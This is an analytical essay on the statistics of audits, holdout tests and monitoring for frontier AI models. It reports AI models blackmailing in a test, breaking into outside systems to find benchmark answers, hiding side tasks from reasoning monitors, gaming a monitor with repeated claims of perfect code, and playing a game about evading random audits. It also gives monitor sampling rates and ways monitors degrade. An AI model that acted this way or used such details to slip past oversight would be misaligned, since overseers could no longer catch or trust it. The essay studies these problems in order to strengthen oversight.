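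Those under audit must not control whether a check takes place. The EPA generally accepts a station's record if the local agency reports on 75% of the scheduled days, so an agency could in principle leave out many of the worst days. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) developed a way to detect this by checking whether stations stop measuring when local governments have forecast bad air. An auditor can guard against such omissions by counting missing cases as failures. If 15 of 300 sampled cases are missing and the rest pass, the auditor should report that up to 5% of the sample may have failed.

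The subjects also should not be able to see the measurements as they are taken. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, Texas gave a company pollution readings from a nearby monitor every five minutes in 2017, and a news organisation later reported an allegation that the company had used them to adjust its emissions. Oklahoma gave a plant of the same company similar access and withdrew it after it too received an allegation.

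Someone other than the party being audited should choose and pay the auditor, and the fee must cover the cost of the work. Estimating a rare failure rate requires many checks, while deterrence requires a high enough chance of being audited and evidence strong enough to justify a penalty. The audit should also cover obvious substitutes for the behavior it discourages, such as giving jobs to relatives in the Indonesian villages.

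## Which designs carry over to frontier model evaluation

Before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), a company tests what the model can do and how it behaves. These tests lack many of the conditions that the four designs need. Test items are scarce because experts have to write them, and a single run can use a lot of computing time. Developers read full transcripts, which reveal far more than a score. They also run the model on their own computers and can often see the prompts. Often the same company designs the tests, runs them and reports the results.

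### Too few items for a reusable holdout

No known frontier evaluation uses a reusable holdout, and small sample size alone is a strong reason not to. FrontierMath, made by the research institute Epoch AI, is a benchmark of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours, though the hardest take days. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 290 private problems in the main set (Tiers 1–3) and 48 in the hardest set (Tier 4). Noise strong enough to weaken the majority-vote attack would have a standard deviation of about 18 points on the main set and 43 points on the hardest. Thresholdout would add less noise, but its answers could still be wrong by several points.

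The reusable holdout is unsuited to most tests before release, but it would suit a test with many items that take little work to write and grade. If an outside body held 50,000 short harmful requests, and a program could judge whether a model refused each one, the same noise would have a standard deviation of only 1.3 points. That would be precise enough to compare refusal rates, but not to measure a failure that happens once in 10,000 requests.

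### Tests that steer training

Safety teams often test a model while it is still in training. In 2025 Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4 for hidden goals, deception and other signs of misalignment, a mismatch between what a model does or aims at and what its developers intend. The team studied snapshots saved during training as well as the final version, using more than a dozen kinds of behavioural test and hundreds of hours of conversation. Anthropic (2025) later described the audit in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

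When Anthropic first published the results, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, objected to the apparent procedure. If developers run the same tests on one snapshot after another, adjust the training in response, and release the model once it passes, the released model is certain to pass. Readers can't tell from the pass whether the model is well aligned, has learned to behave well only in the tested situations, or has recognised the tests and hidden its goals.

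Luck alone can produce such a pass. If a badly behaved snapshot has a 10% chance of passing and a developer tests 20 independent ones, the chance that at least one passes is 88%. Snapshots from a single training run resemble one another, which lowers that figure, but adjusting the training after each failure raises it.

A member of the assessment team replied that the team had not worked this way. Most of the tests were searches, by people and by software, for situations in which the model would misbehave, rather than fixed sets of prompts. The team had also left some problems largely alone. In one scenario the model resorted to blackmail, and because the team didn't understand why, the only specific remedy would have been to train it on near-copies of that scenario, which the team considered too narrow a fix. The team member conceded that searches have the same problem, since a developer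 can keep adjusting a model until the best available search finds nothing, but did not think the team had done much of this. The assessment, the team member added, was never meant to prove the model safe, and the main argument for releasing the model was that it lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe.

A colleague explained that the team had given less weight to tests whose results had strongly influenced training, but had not deliberately held back any test until the end. Holding one back would have answered nostalgebraist's objection more directly than any of these replies.

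According to Anthropic's report, the early results mainly influenced broad training choices, such as how much of the training to devote to avoiding harm. But the team also used its automated auditor, an AI system that invents test scenarios, to make a few dozen prompts for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The same auditor produced many of the audit's findings. Anthropic argues that this did no damage, because there were too few episodes to teach the model about the tests in general, and its behaviour did not noticeably change even in the narrow areas they covered. The auditor also invents new scenarios each time, and the team added dozens of new tests after making the training prompts.

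The lack of any visible change is good evidence that this small experiment was harmless. The variety of the auditor's scenarios is a weaker defence in larger experiments, because a model trained on thousands of them could learn what they have in common, much as some programs in Gallego's graphics-chip study fitted the statistics of the known data.

More troublingly, Anthropic also discloses that training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in the reasoning it can write out before answering. Tests of its ability to secretly sabotage work relied partly on reading that reasoning. According to Anthropic, internal miscommunication about this became clear only when METR, an outside evaluation group that reviewed the report, asked questions. A developer may therefore not know which of its indicators training has affected.

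Published research can affect a model's behaviour too. An early snapshot of Opus 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's experiments, probably because its training data included the published transcripts. The team then largely removed the behaviour.

### When a pass is evidence

A thought experiment by Matt MacDermott shows why it matters how a developer uses a test. Suppose a developer has many ideas for training a model, and 10% of them would produce an aligned model. The developer also has a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the model is aligned.

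If the developer saves the test until training is over, discards any model that fails and tries another idea, a pass is useful evidence. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. A model that passes is therefore aligned with probability 50%. In terms of odds, the calculation is

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that an aligned model passes / chance that a misaligned model passes)

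which here is 1/9 × 9 = 1, or even odds.

Now suppose the developer trains the model to pass, and the test is easy to fool, meaning a small change would let any failing misaligned model pass while staying misaligned. Training will probably find that small change, because making the model aligned would take a much larger one. Almost every model then passes, and only about 10% of them are aligned, the same share as without the test. Unlike the 50%, which follows arithmetically from the assumptions, the 10% depends on a plausible guess about what training does.

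Saving the test helps much less if good ideas are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the probability of alignment to just 2%. MacDermott accepts this objection. Several independent tests could substitute for one good test, but a model would have to pass seven of this quality to raise the probability above 50%, and tests designed by one team are unlikely to be independent.

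The ideas may also succeed or fail together. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if four models fail before the fifth passes, those failures are strong evidence that none of the ideas works, and the fifth model's chance of being aligned is only about 1 in 6,600. Readers therefore need to know how many models a developer discarded, which a register of all attempts would show.

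A published response to MacDermott points out that training on the test can sometimes be the better choice, because although it makes the test less informative, it may also increase the share of models that are aligned. For example, a developer might raise that share from 10% to 60% by rewarding good test results early, while the model is too weak to fool the test. Even if every finished model then passes, making the test uninformative, the developer has a 60% chance of an aligned model, compared with 50% if it had saved the test. If the share rose only to 30%, saving the test would have been better.

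The response also points out that only 18% of models pass in MacDermott's example, so a developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that does. A company that can afford only one or two full training runs may have to use whatever model it gets, in which case it benefits more from better training than from a more trustworthy test. A company with more attempts should use the failures to learn which ideas are bad, rather than draw another model at random.

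The percentages in these examples are invented, and the real ones are hard to measure. Anthropic offers a little evidence about how often an audit detects misalignment. In two exercises, researchers tested its methods on models that had deliberately been given a misaligned behaviour, and the methods caught it both times. Two successes in two trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the detection rate is above about 22%.

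### A budget of pass-or-fail answers

A developer can train on some tests and reserve others for the release decision, with a cap on queries to the reserved tests to limit how much information about them leaks. Suppose an outside body holds 300 hidden scenarios, drawn at random from a large supply, and a model passes only if it misbehaves in none of them. If a developer submits only one model and it passes, its true failure rate on such scenarios is below 1%, with 95% confidence.

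Suppose the developer can now submit up to five models, hears only "fail" after each unsuccessful attempt, and stops at the first pass. Such predictable answers reduce precision only slightly, as with the generic holdout. The bound rises to 1.5%, or to 2.3% with 50 attempts. A few hundred scenarios are therefore enough for a useful guarantee, although they can't rule out much rarer failures.

Releasing transcripts would break this guarantee. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 1,000-token transcript could in principle carry as much information as 16,600 yes-or-no answers. By the counting argument, keeping the error in a score within 10 points after that many answers would require about 576,000 items. The real risk is much smaller because most of the information in a transcript is useless for tuning, but nobody can say how much smaller.

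Safety teams will find the restriction difficult, because a result of "fail" doesn't show what went wrong. They would have to look for the cause with the tests they use during training. Bertran and colleagues' agents did just as well when they were told only about new record scores, which is encouraging, but finding the cause of a rare dangerous behaviour is probably harder than raising a score.

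A query budget carries over to frontier evaluation more easily than the other designs, because it needs few items and no new technology. It needs an evaluator that can withhold the transcripts from the developer and refuse further tests once the developer has used up its attempts. A developer that tests its own model can adopt the same rule, but outsiders would have to trust that it followed the rule.

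### FrontierMath and who holds the questions

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. The mathematicians who wrote its problems worked under strict secrecy, and many people assumed that no AI company would see the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models, according to *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*. A new version of Epoch AI's paper, dated the same day, thanked OpenAI for its support. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, then pointed out that many contributors had not known who was paying.

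Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to all the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that it would not receive. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. In a reply to the LessWrong post, an Epoch AI representative apologised for not insisting on more openness.

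Epoch AI was still preparing the 50 held-back problems when OpenAI announced o3's score, so it could not yet check the result on problems OpenAI had not seen. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on FrontierMath. Critics replied that under this agreement OpenAI could still run many small experimental models on the problems and keep the methods that scored best. That would be adaptive analysis, and rivals without the problems couldn't do the same. OpenAI staff denied using the problems to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders cannot check either the promise or the denial.

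Later scores allow a rough test of whether OpenAI's access helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives separate results for the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and for those that Epoch AI holds back. OpenAI has the questions but not the solutions for the held-back problems in Tiers 1–3, and it has neither for those in Tier 4.

| GPT-5.4 Pro's score | OpenAI has the solutions | Held back |
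|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

If access had inflated the scores, the model should have done better on the problems in the middle column. It did so on Tiers 1–3 but not on Tier 4, and neither difference is statistically significant. With so few held-back problems, these results are weak evidence either way. On Tiers 1–3, the plausible range runs from a 4-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage. Epoch AI would need about 390 problems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point advantage.

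The held-back Tier 4 problems may also be easier than the others. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the earlier model GPT-5 Pro solved five of those 20 problems and three of the other 28. Epoch AI could estimate the difference in difficulty from the scores of other companies' models, whose makers have seen neither set of problems.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so all earlier scores, including those in the table, are less reliable than they seemed. Keeping a problem secret also doesn't guarantee that it is new. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems, apparently by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

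Even held-back problems usually reach the developer's computers during a test. Epoch AI avoided this with one DeepSeek model by running it on another company's servers. That was possible only because DeepSeek had published the model's weights, the numbers a trained model consists of. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret.

### The double-blind pilot

Google DeepMind tried to solve this problem for a model with secret weights in a pilot in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that until then one side had always had to take the risk of handing over its prompts or its model. The pilot put both in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues,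 2026) describes the procedure.

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the prompts and the code for the test.
2. One of them starts an enclave on rented computers. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and checks that it is the software they agreed on.
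4. If their programs have to work closely together, the parties can exchange dummy versions of the model and the test to write their code against.
5. Both upload their material in encrypted form. They may black out secret parts of their code, provided that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it.
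7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party or parties they have chosen. They then shut it down.

AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI systems, used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The prompts came from a reserve that the industry consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own private test. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the model's responses, and the evaluators did not see the weights. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses. A 2024 trial had used similar technology, but only with an old public model and public questions, so neither side risked exposing anything confidential.

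The evaluator still has to trust that the maker of the chips and the company that runs the computers won't work together to break into the enclave. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the computers, and signed and verified the report that identified the enclave's software. AVERI therefore relied heavily on the company it was testing. It also couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model, because replacing the secret parts would have taken Google a great deal of work. This weakened step 5, which is meant to assure the evaluator that the developer's code can't copy the prompts. Trask and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that AVERI knowingly accepted it.

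The fingerprint identifies software but does not by itself show that the weights Google uploaded are the ones its customers use. The parties could add a fingerprint of the weights and compare it with the released model. The pilot also tested only a small model, already on the market, on a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many chips working together. Tests of agents that browse the internet would need outside connections, which an enclave is designed to block.

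As with any private test, hiding the prompts does not prevent tuning to the scores. The published procedure sets no limit on repeated runs, but the evaluator can impose one because no code runs until both parties approve it. The evaluator could, for example, agree to three runs and tell the developer only whether each version passed. The enclave could also contain a reusable holdout whose code both sides had checked. Someone would have to count the runs across enclaves, since the parties shut each one down after use.

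The examiner can also control both the questions and the computers. NIST has announced a programme that tests volunteered models on unseen data in a closed environment, but the first three tasks are in image analysis. The developer of a frontier model would also have to let the agency hold its weights.

Secrecy also depends on computer security. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for a benchmark's solutions.

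Private tests can work for frontier models if an independent body controls the questions and answers before the first score is announced, and limits how many results it gives back. Rotation is practical for short prompts like those in the pilot, because writers can produce many of them. It is much harder for a test like FrontierMath, where each new problem takes an expert a long time to write and may still contain an error.

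### Random checks of the developer's records

Random audits of a model add little surprise before release, because most of what the model does at that stage is a test or a training exercise. They are more useful for checking the developer. A contributor to the Claude 4 assessment suggested offhand that neutral experts could skim the tens of thousands of pages of examples and small tests behind such a document and say whether they agreed with its conclusions.

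The experts would tell the public more by regrading a random sample of transcripts than by skimming them. If they regraded 300 randomly chosen transcripts and agreed with the developer every time, they could say with 95% confidence that they would dispute fewer than 1% of all its grades. The sample must come from every test the developer ran, including those it abandoned, so the developer needs a register of all its runs. The developer could leave some out, so the auditors would also need to check the register against records that are harder to alter, such as those of computing use. The audit can estimate errors, but it won't deter them unless misleading reports carry a penalty.

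An audit of the model itself works only if the model can't tell which cases the auditor will check. Anthropic examined this with a simple game in its assessment of Opus 4. The model received a long series of requests, with no memory from one to the next. Anthropic told it to misbehave at least once, but never in the 10% of cases that an auditor would check. When nothing distinguished the audited cases, the best possible strategy would have won about 70% of the time. Opus 4 won none of its games of 500 requests or more when it had to decide without writing out its reasoning. It lost because it lacked the skill to misbehave rarely enough, so its losses don't show that a 10% audit is a strong defence.

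In another version, the audited requests looked like test questions and the rest looked like messages from real users. Opus 4 won 75% of its 5,000-request games, compared with 6% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic notes that the test questions were easy to recognise, but calls the improvement concerning.

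## Which designs carry over to the oversight of deployed AI

Once a company has released a model, users constantly supply new cases, so testers rarely need to reuse old items. But testers lack reliable judgements of these cases, because an expert may need minutes or hours to decide whether a medical answer was sound or whether a coding agent weakened a security check, and privacy rules limit which conversations anyone may read.

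The worst failures are also rare. If a service handles 100 million conversations a day and one in a million goes badly wrong, there are 100 serious failures a day. But by the 3/*n* rule, it takes about three million checks that find no failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. At five minutes per check, one person would need about 125 years of full-time work.

### Sampling live use

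AI systems therefore do most of the checking. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the monitors that read samples of internal traffic, the company's own use of its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's security content, lists how much of each kind of traffic the monitors read.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
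| Answers with extended reasoning from common agent software | Answer only | All |
| Answers with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Answer only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls by common coding agents | Prompt and answer | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and answer | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and answer | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage removes false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 cases a week by hand. The monitors pass these cases on because they look suspicious, so reading them can't show how much the monitors miss. If the 50 were instead a random sample, a year without failures would put the failure rate below about 1 in 870.

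Anthropic argues that a model would have to attempt serious harm many times to succeed, and that monitoring would probably catch at least one attempt. The number of attempts needed to catch one depends heavily on the share of traffic sampled. Suppose a monitor recognises 80% of the harmful attempts it reads, and each attempt has an independent chance of being sampled. At a 25% sampling rate, the monitor has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 14 attempts. At 0.2%, reaching the same chance takes about 1,870 attempts. According to the same commentary, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%.

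Sampling also requires a complete list of cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts in which the company thought a model might have reached the internet. The search found three break-ins to real outside systems. A fourth turned up in a set of transcripts that the company had overlooked, so no sample of the original 141,000 could have included it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests and training for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found nothing else as serious.

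In another incident, an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task. That agent started others, one of which deleted a large number of computing jobs. People noticed, but without a record, Anthropic couldn't confirm its belief that the deletion was an honest mistake.

A monitor that raises no alarms may also have stopped running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting disabled Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers on conversations with contractors who gave feedback on its models. The setting also disabled the log of flags, so a count of alarms would have shown none. Anthropic later ran another model over the conversations it had kept, and reviewers found no serious misuse in the 62 that the model flagged, leaving aside those from deliberate safety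 tests.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an engineer's commentary, recommends regularly feeding known violations to a monitor to check that it still works. If a company plants 300 violations and the monitor catches them all, the company can be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of violations like those. Real violations may be harder to spot, particularly if a capable model is trying to hide them.

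### Prediction-powered inference

When failures are common enough to appear in a modest sample, a company can combine a cheap automated grader with a few human judgements. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. The grader judges all *N* conversations, and experts judge *n* of them, drawn at random. Each verdict is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate is

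grader's average over all *N* cases + average of (expert's verdict − grader's verdict) over the *n* sampled cases

The first term is precise but includes the grader's mistakes. The second estimates how far those mistakes have shifted the average and removes the shift. The result is therefore an unbiased estimate of what the experts would have found if they had read everything, even if the grader is poor. Its standard error is approximately

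√(variance of the grader's verdicts / *N* + variance of the differences / *n*)

With millions of graded conversations the first part almost vanishes, and the precision depends on how often the grader and the experts agree.

Suppose a grader looks for factual errors in a million conversations and flags 22.0% of them. Experts read a random 1,000, with these results:

| | Experts find an error | Experts find no error |
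|---|---|---|
| Grader flags the conversation | 175 | 35 |
| Grader does not flag it | 20 | 770 |

The grader missed 20 errors and raised 35 false alarms, so the correction is (20 − 35)/1,000, or −1.5 points. The estimated error rate is 20.5%, with a margin of about 1.5 points either way at 95% confidence. The experts' verdicts alone would give 19.5%, with a margin of about 2.5 points. Matching the smaller margin without the grader would take about 2,900 expert verdicts.

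A grader that often disagrees with the experts saves less work, and it can widen the margin of error unless the analyst gives its verdicts less weight. Hardt reports that when the grader is no better than the model it judges, it helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels would. The company also must not use the 1,000 expert verdicts to develop the grader. If it tunes the grader to agree with them, the grader will look more accurate on those conversations than on the rest, and the correction will be wrong.

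The 3/*n* rule still applies to this method. Suppose a grader reads ten million conversations in search of a rarer failure and flags 10,000. Experts check 1,000 of the flagged conversations and find 50 real failures, which suggests about 500 in all the flagged conversations. They also read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find none. The failure rate among the unflagged could still be as high as 0.1%, so the grader may have missed nearly 10,000 failures. Checking more flagged conversations would sharpen the estimate of 500 but would not reduce the uncertainty about missed failures.

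A more serious problem arises when the experts and the grader miss the same mistakes. Suppose the true error rate in the first example is 26%, because in another 5.5% of conversations the model makes a mistake so plausible that neither the grader nor the experts notice it. Because their verdicts agree on these conversations, the correction doesn't change and the estimate stays at 20.5%. More expert verdicts would narrow the margin of error without bringing the estimate closer to 26%. Only a different kind of evidence, such as whether the code later failed or the patient recovered, would reveal these mistakes.

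### Monitors kept out of training

A developer can use one monitor to shape a model's training and reserve another, as a kind of holdout, for checking the result. The reserved monitor works only if a model that learns to get past the first monitor doesn't also become harder for the second to catch.

Researchers tested this in 2026 by training a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on programming tasks. The model scored a point if its code passed one public test, so it could easily cheat by writing code that just returned the expected answer. In many of the runs, it lost up to a point if a monitor rated its work as suspicious. The researchers trained the model against one monitor at a time and measured the effect on the others.

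They compared six monitors. Four used a language model to rate how suspicious the work looked. Claude Haiku 3 and a stronger DeepSeek chat model each did this in two versions, one reading only the final output and the other also reading the written reasoning. The other two monitors were probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of cheating or deception. They ran the probes on an unchanged copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text. Any decline in a probe's performance therefore came from a change in what the trained model wrote, not in how it represented deception internally.

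To measure how well each monitor separated cheating from honest work, the researchers used

*d*′ = (average suspicion of cheating − average suspicion of honest work) / standard deviation

Training against the weaker language-model monitor seemed to make the probes less useful, and training against a probe made the language-model monitors less useful. Training against the stronger language-model monitor tended to make most of the other monitors better at spotting cheating. The model being trained seldom found a way to fool the stronger monitor.

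The side effect can be large. In one run, the researchers trained the model against the weaker monitor that read its reasoning, and the model began to repeat hundreds of times that its code was perfect. The weak monitors could no longer tell cheating from honest work. The strong monitor that read both reasoning and output was not used in the training, but its *d*′ still fell from 3.75 to 1.25. If suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the monitor's threshold is set to flag 1% of honest work, the share of cheating it catches would fall from about 92% to 14%.

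The strong monitor still gave cheating high suspicion scores, but it had begun to give honest work high scores too, because the model used the same odd language in both. In some other cases, the scores for cheating fell but remained distinguishable from those for honest work. A developer can fix this second problem by choosing a new threshold after training, but needs new examples of known cheating to do so.

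These results come from a few dozen runs with one small model and one kind of task, and many of the estimates have wide margins of error. They are good evidence that a monitor can deteriorate without anyone training against it, but they give little guidance on which pairs of monitors are safe to combine. The researchers could not predict even the direction of the effects between probes and language models. A developer that plans to rely on a reserved monitor should therefore first run a similar experiment with the monitors and the kind of model it intends to use.

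The decline was usually gradual, so checking the reserved monitor a few times during training would often reveal it. But changing the training in response to each check would turn the reserved monitor into another training target.

### Reasoning exposed to grading

Developers can also train against a monitor by accident. Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. If the program that scores the model during training also has access to this reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that the scorer had access to reasoning in several training runs (the passage is quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic estimated that this affected 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, and less than 0.3% for Opus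 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

These estimates may not be final. Anthropic said it had previously believed that it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites an earlier figure of about 8% for Mythos Preview, from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026). The two percentages may not measure exactly the same thing.

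Anthropic believes that the exposure substantially weakened monitoring of Mythos Preview, which was unusually successful at hiding forbidden side tasks from a monitor that could read its reasoning. This success suggests that the exposure had an effect, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable than the model before it, which could have made it better at hiding things. Anthropic found no sign that the model's reasoning had become a less faithful account of how it reached its answers. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, the company now hides reasoning from scoring programs by default and is adding tripwires to detect leaks.

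Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that OpenAI found exposure similar to Anthropic's in the training of some recent models after building an automatic system to search for it. Companies without such a system may have the same problem without knowing it.

Even without these accidents, written reasoning may become a weaker indicator. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two warning signs at OpenAI: how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write in it. Better basic training and some design changes improved the first ability, and reinforcement learning could increase the second. The researchers consider both measures imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder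 to monitor in this way. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

### METR's review

Anthropic's August report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that it was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made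 them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

An argument based on models' limited abilities becomes weaker as models become more capable, so Anthropic will need better evidence from its monitors even if its current conclusion is right.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. A veto can still mislead readers when a company commissions many reviews, because they see only the reviews the company allows. This was not a problem for METR's review, which was critical and was published, but it would make a series of favourable reviews hard to interpret.

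### An outside auditor with few queries

An auditor without access to a company's records can still send questions to its model and examine the answers. The company might later change the model so that it gives the same answers to those questions but behaves differently elsewhere. In *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if every model that the auditor considers possible, and that would give the same answers, has nearly the same value of the audited property. The property they audit is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions.

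Suppose a bank's model approves every loan applicant whose income is above a secret cutoff. An auditor has a list of 1,000 applicants in order of income and wants to compare approval rates for men and women. The auditor first checks the model's decision on the applicant in the middle. If the model rejects that person, the cutoff must be higher, so the auditor next checks the applicant in the middle of the higher-income half. After ten checks, the auditor knows where the cutoff falls and can work out all 1,000 decisions. If the bank switched to another cutoff model that gave the same ten answers, every decision on the list would stay the same.

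Ten randomly chosen questions would typically leave about 180 applicants between the highest income known to be rejected and the lowest known to be approved. The bank could move its cutoff anywhere in that gap without contradicting any of its earlier answers.

This advantage depends on knowing that the model uses a simple cutoff. Augustin Godinot and colleagues proved in 2024 that if a company's model is flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing questions does better than random sampling for properties of this kind. If the bank's model can decide on each applicant separately, an auditor can't learn anything certain about the other 990 from ten answers. Large language models are extremely flexible, so an auditor can't expect to determine their behaviour with a few well-chosen questions.

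The method also assumes that the auditor is testing the same model that customers use. A company that recognises the auditor's account can send its questions to a better-behaved model. An auditor of a language model would therefore do better to ask questions that resemble ordinary use, from accounts the company can't identify, and to repeat the test later with new questions. A clean result on such questions is still weak evidence of how the model behaves with users who ask different ones or hold much longer conversations, which is a problem of construct validity.

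### What the law requires

The main AI laws in force allow surprise checks but don't require regular random checks of deployed systems. The European Union's AI Act lets national authorities use the powers in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which include inspecting without notice and obtaining product samples under a cover identity. Authorities may use these powers remotely, so they could in principle test a system through an ordinary-looking account. Under rules that take effect in stages, the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but it doesn't require them to sample cases at random. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself, but has no duty to do so at random.

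An older, stricter EU law on medical devices requires the outside bodies that certify many devices to make unannounced visits to the manufacturers, at random times and at least once every five years. This requirement covers some medical AI software, but a visit every few years provides little information about how a system behaves from day to day.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't set up random inspections. A Chinese technical standard for generative AI services requires testers to draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The developer can run this assessment itself, and it is used mainly before launch.

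Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of them yet law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They include Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but this wouldn't by itself reveal how the model behaves after release.

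The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would be well placed to draw random samples of live use without warning, if the law gave them access to complete records and a way to protect users' privacy. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. This liability could supply the penalty audits need to deter a company from cutting corners, if people can trace the harm to the model.

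### Verdicts for deployed AI

The reusable holdout is of little use to a company that can see its own live traffic. When a program can grade the cases, a million new ones are usually available, so the company has no reason to protect the old ones. When experts have to grade them, the company may have only 1,000, and on a test that small the noise the design adds would hide most real differences. The design could be more useful to outside researchers who want statistics from a company's records, because the noise that prevents overfitting can also hide individual users' conversations. The noise would have to be strong enough to hide everything one user had written, not just a single message.

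A query budget suits reserved monitors and sets of expert verdicts. Suppose a developer tests five versions of a model on the same 1,000 hidden prompts, learns only whether each version's failure rate is acceptable, and then measures the final version on those prompts. By the counting argument, reusing the prompts widens the error bound from 4.3 to 6.0 percentage points. Even with a query budget, training against one monitor can weaken another, so the developer has to test for that separately. A company can't sensibly limit what it learns from real incidents, since it has to fix them. It should instead set aside a random sample of live cases purely for measurement and look for problems in the others.

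Live use already provides the new cases that organisers of rotated tests have to pay for. The material worth keeping private is the reserved monitor, its instructions and examples of what it catches. Even this is difficult to keep out of training data. Anthropic tried to filter out transcripts that had affected Claude Opus 4, but some websites had copied them before the transcripts' publishers added canary strings, and a faulty setting let the material through for several generations of models. Anthropic now suspects that all its production models with knowledge from after December 2024 trained on some of it. A company should therefore assume that its next model will have trained on anything published about its monitors.

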